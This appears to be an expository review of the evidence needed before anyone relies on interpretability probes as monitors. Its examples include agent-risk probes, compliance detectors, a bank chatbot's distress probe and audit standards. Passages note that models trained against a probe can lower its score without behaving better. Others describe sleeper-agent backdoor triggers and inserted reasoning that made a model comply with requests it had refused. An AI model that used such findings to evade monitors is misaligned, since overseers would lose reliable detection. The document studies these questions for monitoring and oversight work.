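Someone who cares only about prediction should choose whichever probe predicts best, even if nobody can explain its scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a study from the bank Barclays, compared probes that read a model's raw activations with probes that read sparse-autoencoder features. Just before an AI agent acts, the probes predict whether it needs an external tool, such as a market-data search, and whether its next action carries low, medium or high risk. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on held-out data similar to the training data and on a new benchmark.

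| Prediction | Data | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, autoencoder | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | Held-out | 81.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| Risk of action | Held-out | 96.3 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Tool needed | New benchmark | 81.9 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 87.6 |
| Risk of action | New benchmark | 52.9 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 46.6 |

The raw probes did better than the autoencoder probes in seven of the eight comparisons. The autoencoder probes' held-out risk scores are also less impressive than they look, because most actions were low-risk. Always answering "low" would have been right 86.7 per cent of the time for Gemma and 88.8 per cent for GPT-OSS.

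Tatsat and Shater still prefer the autoencoder probes for banking because, unlike the raw probes, they show staff who review an alarm which features contributed to it. Gemma's risk probe, for example, relied most on features labelled as passwords, logins and account security. A reviewer who knew this might suspect that the probe would overlook a dangerous payment in a conversation that never mentioned a password.

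However, some of the features explain little. The GPT-OSS probe for whether the agent needs a tool relied on features labelled as numbers and as legal language, and such labels can be unreliable. In a small test, removing the ten most important features changed four of ten decisions by the GPT-OSS probe, but removing 200 changed only one of ten by the Gemma probe. A short list of features would therefore not explain the Gemma probe's alarms. These removals also show only what the probe uses, not what the agent uses. A bank could raise alarms with the raw probe and investigate them with the autoencoder, but the autoencoder might not capture what the raw probe detected.

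### Compliance detectors that ignore the rule

Companies also use automated detectors to check whether something breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long they may keep personal data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detectors' verdicts depend on the rule. Given a rule and a description of a case, their difference-of-means probe separated violations from compliant cases with an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, the AUROC was 0.955. It was also 0.955 when they substituted a rule from a different area, but only 0.563 when they kept the rule and deleted the case.

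The probe had apparently learned to recognise cases that sound like violations. A direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews did nearly as well, with an average AUROC of 0.914.

In many benchmarks the answer can be predicted from the case alone, so Sadhu and colleagues built one where it can't. Each of its 200 sets combines two rules with two cases. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other requires it to keep them for at least a year. Keeping records for 400 days breaks only the first rule, and deleting them after 30 days breaks only the second. A detector must use the rule and the case together to do better than chance.

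The original probe had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54 on this test, depending on the model. The best probe fitted to the new data reached 0.67. A guard model, a separate language model built to apply whatever policy it is given, scored 0.535. In another test, this guard usually cited the right clause, but replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1 per cent of cases. A general language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step, although Sadhu and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on only 40 of the sets.

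A pragmatist can reply that a general sense of risk is still useful for deciding which cases a lawyer should read first. That is reasonable, as long as the company doesn't tell a regulator that it is monitoring a particular rule. If the law raised the permitted period from 90 days to two years, the probe would probably keep flagging the same cases.

### When the inputs or the model change

A probe's error rate can change with the data, even if its decision rule stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained their linear probe on short requests, and it missed almost every attack hidden in very long ones, probably because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens drowned out the few harmful ones. When Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on safety data and tested it on compliance data, or the reverse, it did no better than chance. Even between more similar sources, where the probe's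 ranking of examples partly carried over, keeping the old threshold could produce false-alarm rates of 77 to 94 per cent.

Reading more of a model's internals doesn't necessarily help a detector with unfamiliar cases. Goyal, Cen and Ho varied how many layers an auditor's lie detector could read (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Reading more layers did not always improve the detector on kinds of lie missing from its training data, but making it larger continued to help.

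Updating the monitored model changes its activations, so the developer has to check the probe again. Sadhu and colleagues needed only ten labelled pairs to refit their probe and bring its AUROC on fine-tuned models to within 0.007 of its original value. Setting a new threshold takes more data, at least 59 independent harmless cases by Gao's calculation. Training a model against a probe can also stop the probe from predicting behaviour, because the model may learn to lower the score without behaving any better.

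### Can anyone foresee where an unexplained alarm will fail?

Critics of the pragmatic position argue that an error rate describes only past cases. Using it to predict future errors assumes that new cases resemble the old ones in every respect that affects the probe, and nobody can say which respects those are without some idea of what the probe responds to. Once people know that a compliance probe responds to cases that sound risky, they can predict that it will fail when the rule changes, which they could not have predicted from its AUROC of 0.952.

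A pragmatist might argue that developers can rely on a probe without knowing why it works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Doctors learned when aspirin was safe by observing patients, and developers can likewise keep measuring a probe's errors after deployment. This works well for false alarms, because reviewers examine the flagged cases and soon notice if more of them are harmless.

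Misses are much harder to notice. In the example of 100,000 requests, only five of the 98,906 unflagged requests are harmful. If staff read 1,000 unflagged requests chosen at random, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the probe deteriorated and missed half of the harmful requests, a sample of that size would still probably contain no harmful requests. The pragmatic position is therefore strongest where people would find out about misses anyway, as they would with a probe that predicts which customers will complain.

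When a probe's misses stay hidden, the developer has to test it with planted cases, and choosing good ones requires a guess about what the probe responds to. A developer who suspects that a compliance probe responds to alarming language would plant violations that sound routine, such as a friendly memo about keeping customers' files for an extra year. Without that suspicion, the developer might plant only obvious violations, and the probe would pass the test even if it missed the routine-sounding ones.

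## What evidence should be required before anyone relies on a feature?

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers customers' questions and sometimes recommends products. An analyst fits a probe for "customer in financial distress" to the chatbot's activations, using 4,000 conversations labelled by the bank's debt advisers. On held-out conversations the probe has an AUROC of 0.92, and three departments want to use it. Customer support wants to phone flagged customers and offer them a payment plan. Compliance wants to tell the regulator that the chatbot recognises distress and protects struggling customers from unsuitable loans. The credit department wants to lower flagged customers' credit limits.

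In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed standards for the evidence behind such plans. None would accept the AUROC as support for the claim compliance wants to make, but they differ on what else they would accept.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three kinds, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that two things go together. An interventional claim is that changing one changes the other. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

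They turn this rule into a checklist of seven items. For the statement to the regulator, the bank might fill it in like this:

1. **Quantity measured:** the probe's AUROC at one layer.
2. **Kind of evidence:** associational.
3. **Kind of claim:** interventional, because it concerns what distress changes in the chatbot's recommendations.
4. **Is the evidence strong enough?** No.
5. **Explanations not ruled out:** the probe may respond to mentions of welfare benefits, which many struggling customers receive.
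6. **Variations tested:** none yet.
7. **Scope:** chats in English with personal customers, not business customers.

If the answer to item 4 is no, the bank has to weaken the claim or strengthen the evidence. It could tell the regulator only that distress can be decoded from the chatbot's activations, which is true but doesn't show how the chatbot treats anyone. Or it could run an experiment. Suppose the chatbot normally recommends a loan to 10 per cent of distressed customers. When the analyst erases the distress direction, the figure rises to 25 per cent, but removing random directions of the same size leaves it at 10 per cent. The bank can then claim that changing the feature changes loan recommendations under the conditions tested.

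Even the right kind of evidence can fit several explanations, for example when distress and mentions of benefits nearly always occur together in the data. Joshi and colleagues add that some uses need less precision than others. To sort customers into two groups, the bank only needs a representation in which a linear probe can separate them. To steer the chatbot, the bank also needs the representation to separate distress from unrelated concepts, because otherwise steering will change those too.

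In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half the claims were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This figure is rough, since seven models given the same instructions produced rates between 34 and 66 per cent, and their agreement on how strong the claims were fell short of the researchers' target. The researchers warn against treating the result as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable.

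The word "encodes" is one source of difficulty because the pilot study's instructions list it among the strongest claims, while the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. An analyst who wrote that the chatbot "encodes distress" would therefore pass the checklist but count as overclaiming in the study. The analyst could avoid this by writing "A linear probe can predict distress from layer 20".

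### From an effect to a role

Hu and colleagues set out principles for inferring how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. They require evidence that the model uses what it represents, which the bank's erasure experiment provides. They draw the same distinction between representing information and using it in the human brain. Researchers can read the category of a viewed object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those readings predict how people categorise the object.

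The experiment shows that the distress feature is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues also ask what role it plays. It might make the chatbot avoid unsuitable loans, as compliance believes, or it might make the chatbot more sympathetic and less inclined to recommend any product. Under either explanation, erasing the feature should increase loan recommendations. Only under the second should it also increase recommendations for savings accounts and insurance, so the bank can count those recommendations to distinguish the two explanations. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible* (2026) similarly argues that an attention component that is decodable and important for behaviour deserves a label for its meaning only if matched interventions support that label.

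Barez and colleagues propose measuring this by specificity, which is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If erasure changes loan recommendations by 15 percentage points, savings by 3 and insurance by 2, the specificity is 15/20, or 0.75. If it changes all three by 15 points, the specificity is 0.33. The result depends on which behaviours the bank tests, and Barez and colleagues accept that any pass mark may be arbitrary.

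Hu and colleagues also recommend working out how the parts depend on one another. They describe an experiment in which activity in both halves of a mouse's brain predicted the movement it was preparing to make. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the region in both halves, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The halves were partly redundant, and each could restore the other. A bank that erased information about distress at one place in the chatbot and saw no change should check whether another part still carries it.

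The table shows how the two schemes treat four claims the bank might make.

| Claim | Joshi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged customers are more often in distress | The probe's results can suffice, within a stated scope | Mostly outside the principles, which concern mechanisms |
| The feature affects loan recommendations | Needs an intervention | Needs an intervention |
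| The feature protects customers from unsuitable loans | Needs evidence that the effect is specific and carries over to new conditions | Needs tests that rule out other roles |
| The chatbot would not have offered Ms Khan a loan if the feature had been active | Needs counterfactual evidence about her conversation | No separate rule for individual cases |

The schemes require interventions but serve different purposes. The checklist lets the bank stop once its claim is narrow enough for its evidence, which suits a statement to a regulator. Hu and colleagues offer principles for deciding what to investigate next, and they expect researchers to return to earlier questions as findings come in. The principles don't specify when the bank would know enough to act. Requiring the bank to keep investigating before it makes the phone calls would be unreasonable, since the calls depend on the customers'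 circumstances and not on how the chatbot works.

### Reporting standards and audits

In their survey, Barez and colleagues give six standards for research with probes:

- report results on control tasks, such as predicting random labels;
- use the simplest probe that will do;
- test causal relevance by intervening;
- report the trend across layers as well as the best layer;
- distinguish encoding from causal use;
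- check that results are stable across random seeds and splits of the data.

A probe that partly detects benefits could meet all six standards. It would do badly on random labels, as it should, and give stable results as long as the new samples contained the same correlation. Intervening on its direction could change the chatbot's recommendations. Klein's restaurant probes show this risk, since they picked up praise of the food as well as the service. Elsewhere in the survey, Barez and colleagues recommend searching for confounding factors. The bank should treat that as a seventh standard and edit mentions of benefits, as Klein edited praise of the food.

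They don't require causal evidence for every use. Their example is a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. Researchers built the probe from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it. The probe was a good detector on those models, but its success doesn't show that it measured danger.

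*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a system in which outsiders can check interpretability claims and keep revising them. It opens with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performed the same task. A third paper found that both explanations were partly right, but that the methods used had made them impossible to compare. Someone deciding whether to use the network could not have learned this from either of the first two papers.

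One proposal is a system that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would lower the claim's rating and alert the people who follow the claim. Ratings could run from 0 to 1 instead of being pass or fail. The bank's statement to the regulator, for example, would depend on the advisers' labels, the erasure experiment and the version of the chatbot. An update to the chatbot would automatically reopen the question of whether the statement still holds.

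In their invented example of an audit, the verdict depends on how success is measured. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that detect signs of a heart attack in patients' descriptions. Their data, baselines and interventions are sound, and the auditors can reproduce their results. But they measure success only by the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of "urgent", "not urgent" and all other answers from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but it is still only as likely as "not urgent". When the auditors compare the two answers directly, several supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study for clinical use.

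Lan and colleagues also tried a simple automated audit, in which a language model checks whether a written explanation provides evidence on ten points. A sample explanation passed eight and failed two, both about whether the result would hold under different random choices. Such an audit could find gaps quickly, but it would also pass a well-written report of a badly run experiment. The researchers warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

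*Case Study*, a web page that assesses probing, sorts claims about what a model represents into three grades. A claim that rests on a standard probe alone is "proposed". An intervention can raise it to "causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between different methods can raise it to "mechanistically supported". These grades would help a regulator see how strong the bank's evidence was, but only for claims about what the model represents. The support team could have a good alarm for distressed customers even while the claim about what the chatbot represents was still "proposed".

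### Can the test detect what is known to be there?

A bank may also want to rely on a negative result, such as a finding that its chatbot does not use information about customers' disabilities. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, argues that researchers should first try their test on something they know is present. If the test misses it, failing to find something else is only weak evidence that it is absent.

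One test measured how much of a direction lay inside a "moral subspace", a set of three directions derived from texts about moral matters. At the token where the language model OLMo-3 determines whether it will refuse a request, moral directions not used to build the subspace scored 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions, matched to the way the activations vary, was 0.557. Because directions known to be moral scored so low, a low score for the refusal direction would not have been good evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

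This happens because the activations at that token effectively vary in only about 14.7 dimensions. A random direction in a space of d dimensions overlaps with a three-dimensional subspace by roughly √(3/d). That is about 0.03 when d = 4,000, so a moral direction would stand out, but it rises to 0.45 when d = 14.7, where almost any direction would overlap substantially with the subspace.

Another negative result came from too few requests to show that deliberation could push GPT-OSS-20B only towards refusal. Reblitz-Richardson took seven requests that the model already refused and inserted reasoning that made them seem innocent. The model still refused all seven, but that result is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 43 per cent. When Reblitz-Richardson used a graded series of insertions, the strongest made the model comply with six of ten requests, and with five of ten in a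 repeat.

Positive results can fail such checks too. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harm" direction seemed to flip 23 per cent of its replies between refusing and complying. In a later comparison at matched strength, the harm direction flipped none, while random directions flipped many borderline replies.

These examples come from a single research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models, so it isn't clear how common such failures are. The precaution is still sensible. Before telling anyone that the chatbot ignores disability, the bank could train a copy to give worse offers to customers who mention a disability, and check whether its test detects the bias. If the test fails to detect this planted bias, the bank can't rely on it to clear the original chatbot, and even a test that succeeds could miss a subtler bias.

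### Judging a feature by the decisions it improves

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work partly by what people can do with it. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests that action. They don't require all research to be actionable, since exploratory work may become useful later.

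They argue, in part, that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. On one benchmark for steering language models, prompting and further training often did better than interpretability methods. The bank should therefore compare its probe with simpler signs of distress, such as missed payments and growing overdrafts. If those signs identify the same customers as early and as accurately, the probe adds nothing, even if it is valid.

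The bank could then test the phone calls by calling a random half of the flagged customers and counting how many in each half fall behind on their bills over the next six months. If the calls help, that result is more direct evidence for support's plan than any experiment on activations. Orgad and colleagues also see practical tests as a check on validity, because an insight that holds up on a real task is less likely to be an artefact of the method.

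Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first task but fail on the second. Suppose the trial takes place in a year when delayed benefit payments push many recipients into debt. A probe that mainly detects whether someone receives benefits would find many people who need help. Once payments are on time again, it would flag recipients who are managing well and miss homeowners struggling with their mortgages.

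Orgad and colleagues partly meet this objection by requiring results to generalise across settings. The objection is also weaker for the calls than for the other plans, because the trial tests the action the bank intends to take, and the bank can repeat the trial when conditions change. But compliance couldn't learn from the trial whether the chatbot uses distress in its recommendations. The trial wouldn't help the credit department either, since lowering someone's limit may have the opposite effect to offering a payment plan.

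### What a true claim doesn't settle

Even if the bank meets all these standards and the probe measures distress, support and the credit department would not have equally good reasons to act on the same evidence that a customer is struggling.

Distress has to be relevant to the decision. It is relevant to an offer of help, but less clearly relevant to a credit limit. A customer who talks openly about money trouble may be more likely to repay than one who hides it, and a sudden cut could cause the default the bank is trying to prevent. The bank would need evidence about repayment, which no study of the chatbot's activations can provide.

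Fairness also depends on the action. If disabled customers are in distress more often, even a perfect probe will flag them more often. Few people would object if the bank then offered them help, but the bank would have to justify cutting off their access to credit. Consent matters because customers opened the chat to ask a question, not to have their circumstances assessed. Many might accept a discreet offer of help, but they would have good reason to stop confiding in the chatbot if they learned that doing so could make them lose access to credit.

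Someone also has to answer for the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that interpretability alone is the wrong standard for explanations of official decisions, because people use those explanations to contest the decisions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, says an accountable decision-maker should explain how the decision follows from the facts, which assumptions it rests on, and what would reverse it. With that explanation, a customer whose limit had fallen could point out that the bank had overlooked a second income, or learn that three months of regular payments would restore the limit. A customer told only "Your distress score was 0.83" would not know what to correct or improve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026),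 a survey of the law and technology, describes mechanistic interpretability as "not yet a compliance instrument".

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) proposes rules for both the evidence and the justification. A regulator would ask seven questions in a fixed order, starting with whether the rules cover the practice. Early questions are whether a system intervenes on people without their consent in response to their inferred states, which the proposal would presumptively prohibit, and whether anyone has told them about the inference. A later question is whether the result affects a major decision, such as access to credit, work or health care. Anyone seeking an exception would have to show legal authority, necessity, proportionality and the lack of a less restrictive alternative.

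Under the proposal, the provider of a general-purpose model would not have to validate every concept that its customers later read from it, so the bank would presumably have to show that the probe measures distress. New evidence, technical changes, incidents and near misses would all require a reassessment. The proposal describes its rules as provisional. Whether they apply to this bank is debatable, because being unable to pay a bill is not a mental state, although the worry that comes with it is.

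Asking about the purpose first could also save the bank work. The bank might reject the credit department's plan for lack of consent or relevance before running any experiments, while the offer of help could go ahead with a modest trial and a notice telling customers how the bank uses their chats.
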